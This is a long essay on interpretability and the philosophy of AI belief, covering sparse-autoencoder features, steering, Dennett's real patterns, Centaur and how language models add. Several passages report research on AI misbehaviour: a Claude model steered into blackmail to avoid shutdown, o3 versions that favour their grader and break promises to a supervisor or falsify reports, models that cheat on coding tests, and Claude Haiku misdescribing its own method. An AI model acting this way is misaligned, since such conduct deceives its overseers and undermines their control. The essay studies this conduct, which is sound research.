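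The result on atomicity is harder for a realist to accept. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein split into pieces that they describe as scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's pieces picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein direction might include something that none of its pieces supplies.

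The training penalty can lead autoencoders to produce such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Because the penalty is on active latents, training favours the nine combined latents, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

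We could test whether the network stores colour separately from shape by subtracting the direction for "red square" from the direction for "blue square", then doing the same with the circles. The two results will be the same if the network simply adds a colour to a shape, and will generally differ if it has a special code for each combination. So there can be a fact about how the network stores colours even when two different dictionaries are usable.

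### Discovered parts, a useful scheme or an imperfect search

One reading of these findings is that researchers discover features that are already part of the network. The case for this reading would be stronger if autoencoders with different seeds, sizes and designs converged on the same directions as they improved, and if removing a direction had the effects expected from its label. GPT-2's stable latents fit this reading fairly well, but the falling overlap in larger dictionaries counts against it, at least as an account of everything an autoencoder finds.

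A second possibility is that features belong to a scheme that researchers choose for its usefulness. Paulo and Belrose favour this view, and Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single true decomposition to find. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level of mechanism. Similarly, one decomposition of a network might be best for controlling its output and another for detecting deception. The strongest evidence for this view would be two different decompositions that predicted the effects of every tested intervention equally well and could be translated into each other. The seed studies don't provide this evidence, because they compare directions rather than predictions.

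In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a non-arbitrary way to choose a scheme, which is to take the shortest description among those that are faithful to each component of the model. They measure brevity by the length of the explanation, and faithfulness by how much one would have to add to correct it. But they accept that the length of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and background, and that the user decides how much error to allow. This matters in the example of the colours and shapes, where six directions make a shorter dictionary than nine, but nine give a shorter description of each input.

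The third reading is that real parts exist but current methods find them imperfectly. The experiment with artificial data supports this possibility, since the search blurred together features that did exist. For language models, this reading would gain support if better methods reduced the disagreement between seeds and also recovered the right parts from networks that researchers had built to contain them. It would become less plausible if methods kept getting better at predicting the effects of interventions but never converged.

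Each of these readings can be right about different latents. There is good reason to think a latent corresponds to a part of the network if it reappears under nearly every seed and removing it makes the model's predictions worse. For an unstable latent, the evidence supports the region it lies in, but its exact direction may only be a result of one training run.

Some researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the standard examples, such as a set of dog neurons in an image model that also seemed to store information about cars. According to Cammarata, no later part of the network reads that combination, so there is no reason to think the network was storing information about cars there. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted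 each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, about 90% of cases had one main function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

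Neurons have a clear advantage as candidates for real parts because everyone who examines the network finds the same ones. The network also applies its simple function to each neuron's sum separately, so neurons have a role in the computation that an arbitrary direction lacks. It is less certain what a neuron stands for. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as "one thing". The two approaches do not always compete. The neurons in these studies sit inside feedforward layers, whereas Leask and colleagues looked for directions in the activations that pass between layers, so a network could have meaningful parts of both kinds.

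### Does steering show that features exist?

Researchers can steer a model by increasing or reducing activity along a direction while the model runs. If this changes what the model writes, it may seem to show that the feature is real. The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument in the 1980s, saying that the best reason to believe in electrons is that physicists can use them to affect other things in predictable ways.

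An effect alone proves much less than this. If we enter (0, 0, 0, 0) into the pair-comparison network and set both h1 and h2 to 1, the answer changes from "yes" to "no". But no input puts the units in that state, which would mean each object was larger than the other. The effect shows only that later layers respond to these units.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), preliminary notes from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a more informative experiment. Two latents from a relative of the sparse autoencoder both responded to the word "green" and to code about green, and both were active when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

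The researchers then looked at which later latents each one influenced. The ineffective latent was connected to latents for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours in software, so they predicted that it would matter if the question asked for such a code. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

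This comes closer to what Hacking had in mind, because the researchers used a hypothesis about one part to predict a specific effect in a new case. It also corrected the label "a feature for green", which described both latents even though one seems to stand for green as a colour name and the other for green as a number.

Such predictions are still difficult. Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking latents and asked a language model to rank the candidates in each. Only one latent per group affected the answer to a given question. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, the model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions, which are based on the passages that activate a latent, and 0.355 when it was also shown the later latents. The usual descriptions are therefore a poor guide to what a latent does.

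Steering by suppressing activity tests something the model was already doing, whereas steering by adding activity may create a state the model never reaches by itself. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refused to blackmail someone over an affair to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. Adding activity along one "desperation" latent made it blackmail, while other latents with similar labels had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects later layers differently from its neighbours. To show that desperation causes blackmail without such interference, researchers would need a case in which the model blackmails unprompted and stops when they suppress the latent.

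Even successful steering doesn't show which set of directions is correct. If several autoencoders divide the same region into different sets of directions, adding activity along any of those directions may change the output. Parasite features also allow precise control, although the model doesn't use them in the way their labels suggest. Steering is better evidence that a feature is a real part of the network when suppressing the feature also works, when the effect is specific, and when someone predicted the effect for a new kind of input.

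### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into parts. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was going better, though Lindsey doesn't consider tools that do this reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

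Lindsey's reasons for this include recent misbehaviour by AI systems, which someone has to investigate, and newer models' ability to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. These are reasons to want results soon, and they don't amount to an admission that features don't exist. Biologists could likewise stop trying to list every reaction in a cell without doubting that the reactions take place.

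The difficulty of giving a complete account is ambiguous evidence about whether the features are real parts of the network. A network might have a definite set of parts that is too large to describe, or it might allow many breakdowns that work equally well, and either would make the original project hard. The change does imply that Anthropic thinks monitoring can be useful without a full list of parts.

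In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. The researchers used independent methods to check their findings.

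A description of this kind can report that the activations contain information about being in a test without identifying the direction that carries it, so it doesn't depend on which dictionary of latents is correct. But it can still be false, because training rewards only the rebuilding of activations, and the two copies might come to use some words as a code for things the words don't normally mean. One check would be to change "this is a test" to "this is a real user" in the description, rebuild the activations from the new text, and put them back into the model. If the model then acted as it does with real users, that would be evidence that the words have their normal meaning.

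## Judging what talk of beliefs and goals commits one to

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test, but philosophers still dispute what "believe" means. "The model believes that Paris is in France" might be true because of a state inside the model, a pattern in what it does, or a set of dispositions, or it might be only a useful story. The choice among these views affects which experiments matter. If researchers search a network and find no state that carries the information, that may refute the sentence on one view but give little evidence against it on another.

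### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

You can often guess a chess program's next move without seeing its code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this method the intentional stance, and in *Real Patterns* (1991) he asked what must be true of the world for it to work so well.

His example is a set of six black-and-white frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that prints them alternates ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, which makes five black bars, but it also gets some dots wrong at random. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "bars, with these exceptions" takes fewer bits if there are few exceptions. When 1% of the dots are wrong, the list has about nine exceptions, at ten bits each. When 25% are wrong, a plain list of exceptions would be longer than the original, but an efficient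 code needs only about 730 bits. When half are wrong, no code takes fewer than 900 bits on average, and nobody can see the bars even though the same program printed the frame.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it point by point, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs and goals are real in this sense if they let us predict a system with far less work than predicting it from its physical state, though with some errors. He imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Applying the rule to trillions of cells would predict the computer's next move perfectly, but a person could predict it fairly well in their head by working out White's best move. That prediction doesn't require any cell or group of cells to stand for a goal such as "protect the queen".

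Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists find useful. He contrasts them with an equally well-defined but useless point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost.

One consequence is that two incompatible accounts of someone's beliefs can be equally good. Davidson had compared such accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which report the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the difference can go deeper. Two people who interpret a woman called Ella may agree about most of her beliefs but bet differently on what she will do, and each may win some bets that the other loses. If neither can improve by studying the losses, Dennett thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. An argument over what a chatbot "really" wants could be like this, though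 one should look for a case that distinguishes the two accounts before concluding that it is.

On this view, failing to find an inner sentence "Paris is in France" doesn't count against ascribing the belief. Internal evidence can refute an ascription only by showing that the pattern of behavior it describes fails in some situations. Suppose we discover that a chess program's code contains only the moves of one famous game. "It wants to win" had predicted the program's play well, but the code shows that this prediction will fail as soon as an opponent departs from that game.

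Research on the internals of AI systems could also make talk of beliefs obsolete. The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a description of people so much better that everyone would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett replied that a more accurate description may be too laborious to use. Both points apply to neural networks. The full list of activations predicts everything a network does, but it is about as impractical to use as the list of 900 dots.

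### Beliefs as inner states

For Fodor, beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also exists among structures in the head. The printing program illustrates his view, because it started with perfect bars and added noise later. Dennett replied with a second set of frames that look much like the first but were made without clean bars. He started with blurred clumps of dots and repeatedly changed small groups of neighbouring dots to their majority colour, which sharpened the edges. Visible bars are therefore weak evidence that the source contained bars, and orderly behaviour is likewise weak evidence of orderly inner beliefs.

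The representational view instead requires finding an internal state that counts as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for such a state in a language model. It should generally be true where we would expect the model to be right, fit with the model's other beliefs, work in the same way across subjects, and guide the model's output.

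These conditions make it possible to refute a claim about a particular state. Researchers trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's activations. It failed on statements containing "not", so it wasn't detecting truth in general. Later work found two relevant directions in the activations, one that separates true statements from false ones across topics and another that also depends on whether the statement is negated.

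*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which the last condition is met but the others are doubtful. Researchers located activations that mattered when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in", then edited the network at that point so that it answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed only what the model outputs after certain words, not a belief about where the tower is.

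Such results refute the claim that *this state* is the belief. To refute "the model believes that the tower is in Paris", a representationalist would also need good evidence that no other state is that belief.

### Beliefs as dispositions

On a dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on some versions also to think and feel, as a believer would. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds such a view, and allows that someone with only some of these dispositions may be somewhere between believing and not believing. A model that places Paris in France when asked directly, but plans a trip as if the city were in Belgium, could be such a case.

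Desires can be treated the same way. Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Friedman and Duede discuss, list eight features and count a system as desiring something if it has enough of them. The features include a tendency to do whatever the system believes will bring the thing about, a tendency to notice information that bears on it, and pleasure when it seems to have happened. Nobody knows how to check for pleasure in a language model, but a system could lack it and still have enough of the other features.

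Ned Block's "Blockhead" is the standard problem for the view that conversational behaviour is enough for belief. It is an imaginary machine that answers by looking up the conversation so far in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. It would have the verbal dispositions of an intelligent speaker, but most people would deny that it believes what it says. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't literally Blockheads, since they produce new text and have a limited capacity to memorise. The example still shows why someone might want to examine a system's internal workings before attributing beliefs to it.

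A dispositionalist has a different reason to look inside, since the weights determine what a model would do in cases nobody has tried. If researchers found that a certain phrase in the prompt would make the model deny that Paris is in France, they would have found a missing disposition. It matters less if nothing about Paris shows up in the activations at a given moment, since a person believes that Paris is in France even while asleep. In his paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers suggests looking for such standing beliefs in a network's weights and for active judgements in its activations.

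### Beliefs in a story

A fictionalist thinks that belief talk is useful but strictly false. Peter Smith, a critic of Dennett, took a similar view of centres of gravity. Calculations that treat the earth and the moon as points work well, but neither is a point.

A related proposal is that a chatbot plays a character, and that the beliefs belong to the character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has normally chosen one, but a language model may not have. So if you generate its final answer several times from the same conversation, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. If one of those answers is a teapot, the statement that the model was thinking of a teapot is true only within the game.

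Internal evidence could show that this reading is wrong in a particular case. Suppose researchers found an internal state that represented "teapot" as the choice from the start, and replacing it with "kettle" changed the later answers to match. Calling the choice a pretence would then leave out something that was guiding the replies. Researchers could also change the character the model plays. If the same state makes the model place Paris in France whether it plays a pirate, a tutor or a customs officer, there is a case for attributing the belief to the model. It is more natural to attribute the belief to the pirate if the state appears only when the model plays that character.

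The fictionalist can accept all these experiments and still deny that states of this kind are beliefs. The dispute is then probably about the word "belief". Like the "as if" paraphrase, this denial leaves open what explains the behaviour.

### Reading a model's thoughts from its activations

Chalmers proposes that researchers should try to identify a model's beliefs and goals from its internals. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as believing *that Paris is in France* or desiring *that I win this game*. Researchers would need to find whole propositions and not just concepts, since a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They would also need to find the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model that represents an earthquake may be predicting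 it, supposing it for the sake of argument, or trying to cause it.

His long-term aim is a "thought logger", a second system that takes the facts about a network and prints the network's attitudes as it runs. An entry for a chess program might list the goal of winning, then an 80% confident judgement that moving the queen will achieve it, and then the goal of moving the queen. This adapts an old philosophical project of working out what someone believes. Davidson's interpreter had only a stranger's behaviour to go on, but David Lewis asked how to do it from all the physical facts. Researchers have nearly all the facts about an AI system's computation.

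Chalmers gets from those facts to a belief by relying on the familiar requirements that a state carry information and that the system use it. Some experiments already test both requirements. Researchers trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network's next moves fit the altered board. In another experiment, separate probes identified names and countries, and a third matched each name to its country, producing propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

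These methods are a long way from a thought logger. Most detect only what the researcher has decided to look for. Training a probe also requires knowing which propositions are true, which is easy in a board game but hard in the real world. The methods detect belief-like states much more readily than goals. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences and may mention goals, but it can omit or misstate what produced the answer.

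The project also assumes that there is something definite to log. If Dennett is right that two accounts of a system's beliefs can be equally good, a logger would have to choose one, and the log would partly reflect that choice. Comparing two loggers built on different principles could show how serious this problem is. It would be a bad sign if they gave different goals for the same run and no intervention could provide evidence for one over the other.

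Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for internal signs of understanding, which is broader than belief. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three forms. A model has conceptual understanding if it brings different descriptions of one thing under a single feature. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them.

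The evidence for the first form includes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature has a causal role in what the model writes, but few people would conclude that the model believed it was a bridge, since having a concept doesn't require believing a particular proposition that contains it.

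They illustrate principled understanding with networks that first memorise their training examples and then, after a long period without visible progress, start solving new ones. The network usually becomes simpler by standard measures during this change. That is a sign of compression inside the network, whereas Dennett's criterion concerns compression in an observer's description.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that such procedures exist alongside memorised text and crude rules of thumb in the same model. So a model may understand one question but not another on the same subject, depending on which mechanism produced each reply.

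### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that this kind of research starts in the wrong place. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A builder may assume, when planning, that a delivery will be late without believing it. Both states guide action, apply across subjects and have to fit with other plans, so a probe that finds a state with these features doesn't show whether it is belief or acceptance.

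Belief should change only with the evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a model treats a mushroom as edible in a quiz but not when someone is about to eat it, although it has the same evidence both times. That would suggest that it had only accepted the claim for the quiz. Researchers have to vary the situation and watch what the model does to find this out.

They also think researchers can too easily find the concepts they started with. In the Othello work, classifying the board by black and white gave very different results from classifying it by whose turn it was. A probe for "true" might be detecting "widely believed by experts", which would fit almost all the same labels.

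Their model for doing better comes from neuroscience. Studying an ostrich feather on its own would not lead anyone to discover flight. Researchers studying electric fish had been applying signals to the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and realised that signals from prey reach a much smaller area. When they applied signals to similarly small areas, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

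One study they recommend examines only models' behavior, not their internals. Geng and colleagues asked language models for their opinions, for example on banning single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which cutlery to use. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This result is useful to anyone deploying a model for long conversations, whether or not the opinions were beliefs.

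The argument shows that a probe tested in one setting can't establish a belief, but not that behavioural evidence should always take priority. Researchers could run the probe in both the quiz and the dangerous case and check whether the same state is present in each. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural evidence also has a weakness, since a model may act differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

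### Centaur and the choices of other people

Centaur is a test case for how much we can conclude from a match in behaviour. Its developers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments rewritten as text. The collection contains more than ten million choices people made in tasks involving memory, learning, gambling and other decisions. Centaur learned to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and that person's earlier choices. It predicted the choices of participants it hadn't seen so well that its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. They also reported that its internal activity had become more like human brain activity.

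Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the step from the first result to the second claim an "ascription fallacy". The fallacy is to explain a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people, when the machine may produce it differently. They add that Centaur's success is unsurprising, since its training rewarded agreement with human choices.

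Much of their evidence comes from the two-step task. A player first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other option's, and a further choice there may bring a reward. Suppose an unusual route leads to a reward. A player who repeats whatever worked will make the same first choice again, while a player who plans ahead will switch, because the other option leads to that second stage more often. Psychologists use this difference to work out how people are deciding.

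Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task, without training them on it. Some of these models fitted the human choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training could also match human brain activity closely. A good fit on this task therefore doesn't show that Centaur's training gave it a human way of deciding. Centaur may still have one, and the general models might share it.

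Researchers partly choose how much similarity to require between a model and what it models. The paper quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A theory of human planning can leave out the protein in neurons, but its steps must correspond to the steps in people. Researchers could look for a value in Centaur's activations that represents how promising each option is, swap it between two games, and see whether the predicted choice changes as a theory of planning implies.

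Centaur's results are even weaker evidence about its own goals. When it predicts that a player will choose the option with the better reward, the goal is the player's. Training rewarded Centaur just as much for predicting a foolish choice that someone actually made. In Dennett's terms, it has found real patterns in people's behaviour. "Centaur wants the reward" would be a poor description of it, because it outputs a losing move whenever it estimates that a person would choose that move.

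### Whose side is the model on?

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is to score highly will behave alike as long as doing what the developers intend earns high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers in training.

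They wrote thousands of documents, such as fake memos, news articles and style guides, in which the grader wanted one thing and another party wanted the opposite. For instance, the grader might prefer double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI system complying, so the models couldn't imitate an example.

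The measure compares the two copies. If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, then

gap = R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the other party. The two parties' wishes must conflict because, in earlier trials, the documents described only one party's wishes and models inferred that the others wanted the same. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please the user.

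The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It generally identified the right party, but a model trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader on three of the four task sets. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Still, the method's findings about which party a model favours deserve less trust than the changes in preference it detects.

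They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions were just better at learning from documents of any kind.

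A further experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
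|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. The results show that it would mostly stop cheating if it thought the grader valued honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same contrast between early and late versions.

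The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat on coding tests through another group's training. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

On a dispositional view, this is nearly direct evidence that the late version of o3 had a goal of pleasing its grader, at least in tasks like these. It would act differently if it thought the grader wanted something else. Dennett could point out that "it wants the grader's approval" is a short description that covers quotation marks, promises and falsified reports. The description fits less well on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, where the rise was smaller and less certain.

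A representationalist also needs evidence of a state that stands for the grader and affects what the model does. Højmark and colleagues define a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about it, but their test measures only the second part. They cite such evidence for a different model, Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers steered it against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. If the same intervention on o3 left the 78-point gap intact, that would count against the claim that o3's representation of its grader caused the gap.

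Someone who prefers to speak of role-play can say that o3 was playing the part of an AI that serves its grader. They would then have to explain why training made that character much more attentive to graders but hardly more attentive to anyone else. The supervisor has the same reason to worry about the promise under either description.

The experiment covers one training run and mostly short tasks. Its conclusions also depend on the documents having changed the intended beliefs and little else, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after. The experiment also doesn't show why a model seeks approval. One model might seek it for its own sake and another only to avoid being retrained, but both would follow the grader in every case above. To tell them apart, researchers would need to test a model when it believes that the grader is watching but that the score can no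 longer affect what happens to the model.

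## A full example: how language models add

A language model can answer 36 + 59 without writing out any working, and at least four research groups have published accounts of how models do this. The accounts refer to rules of thumb, rotating dials, a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit, and a base-ten sum that models also use for counting months. Some of these seemingly conflicting accounts may describe the same steps in different terms, and not all of them concern the same models.

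The method taught in school adds 6 and 9 to get 15 and carries the 1, so the tens digit depends on the carry. A network that adds this way should have an internal state that plays the same role as the carry.

### Four accounts of 36 + 59

The earliest account is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which covers Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. These models treat a small number as a single token, so they output "95" all at once rather than digit by digit.

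The researchers first used activation patching, swapping in activations from other problems, to find which components mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the text, where feedforward layers turn them into an answer. This circuit alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

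Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons in the later layers and found that about 200 per layer (1.5%) were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Suppose that for 36 + 59, one neuron supports answers from 90 to 99, another supports odd answers, and a third supports multiples of 5. Only 95 gets support from all three. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a single coherent algorithm nor memorise every sum.

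Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models store numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The activations for a number a turned out to be close to a weighted combination of a itself and the values

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

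Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial that goes round once every T numbers. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each dial, a method known as the Clock algorithm.

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without full turns | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
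| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The term a, which grows steadily with the number, can rule out 195. No step involves a carry, because the last dial gives the tens digit directly. That dial is almost enough by itself, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could confuse them. The dial for odd and even numbers separates them by 180°.

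In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers' dials together, layers 14 to 18 build the dials for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn them into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they couldn't isolate this step.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable replacement for the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and mapped how the features influenced one another on this problem.

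They found two parallel paths. The rough path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The exact path starts from the final digits. A lookup feature for 6 plus 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5", as if the model had memorised that entry in an addition table. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer even though the estimate is off by 3.

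The most recent account, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle in which it stores the months.

The addition takes place mainly in layer 18 and depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The model also uses these 28 for plain sums. They form groups that match dials of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together indicate where the sum lies on their dial. For 36 + 59, the group for 20 should indicate 15, because 95 is 15 more than a multiple of 20.

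### Claude's explanation of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same features as before.

The explanation is partly right, since the model seems to have memorised what 6 and 9 add up to. It is wrong about the tens digit, which came from an estimate made in parallel with the last digit, not from a carry. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while a different process shaped how it adds, so nothing in training guaranteed that its explanations would match its method.

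Even if Haiku had carried the 1, it might have described the school method only because people usually describe addition that way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an accurate self-report from a grounded one, which depends on the state it describes. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer because training taught it those words, without examining its internal state. The paper's experiments show that models can sometimes report on their internal states accurately, though not consistently. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training could make such reports more faithful, and whether a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can explain them.

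The mismatch concerns a sum that Haiku did without writing out its steps. If a model writes "carry the 1" before it answers, the later steps can depend on that text. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct by blocking the model's attention to one written step at a time. In the fully trained version, blocking steps about carries changed the model's later predictions more than blocking comparable random steps did. So "the model carries the 1" can be true when a model writes out its steps and false when it answers in one word.

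### Which models, and which parts

| Account | Models studied | What must exist for it to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern |
| Clock | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Activations that place each number, and the sum, on several dials |
| Rough and exact paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Separate states for approximate size and for final digits |
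| Shared base-ten sum | Llama-3.1-8B | A state that holds the sum before the model converts it to a month |

The first two studies both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the Clock and base-ten studies both cover Llama-3.1-8B. Llama3-8B is an earlier release with different weights. None of the other three studies included Haiku, so its two paths can't contradict their findings unless someone generalises to all language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's title does generalise, but they doubt that the Clock is the only method. Models of other sizes may learn different methods, and some models need a different one because they split numbers into single digits.

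The accounts also differ in what they add to the list of a network's parts. The neurons exist whichever account is right, and only their function is in dispute. A helix or a dial need not be an additional part, because "the model stores numbers on a dial" can be paraphrased as a statement about how the activations vary with the number. Haiku's features should be added to the list more cautiously because, like an autoencoder's latents, they belong to a separate network that copies the original imperfectly.

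"The model finds the sum first and converts it to a month afterwards" is a computational description. It could be true of a network that had no dials and found the sum by rules of thumb. Feucht and colleagues therefore make two claims, one about the order of the steps and one about the neurons that carry them out. Evidence against the claim about the neurons would not refute the claim about the order.

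### How well each account has been tested

For each problem, Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons whose heuristics applied to it. As a control, they instead switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. Accuracy fell much further when the heuristics applied. This is good evidence that the heuristics at least partly describe what the neurons do. It is weaker evidence for the particular list of heuristics, which the researchers drew up after looking at the neurons. They counted a neuron as following a heuristic if there was enough overlap between the problems that most activated it and the problems the heuristic covers, so a match could be loose.

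Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the dials by putting an idealised version of a number's activations into GPT-J while it worked on a different sum. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer the inserted number should give.

| What they inserted | Largest rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 |
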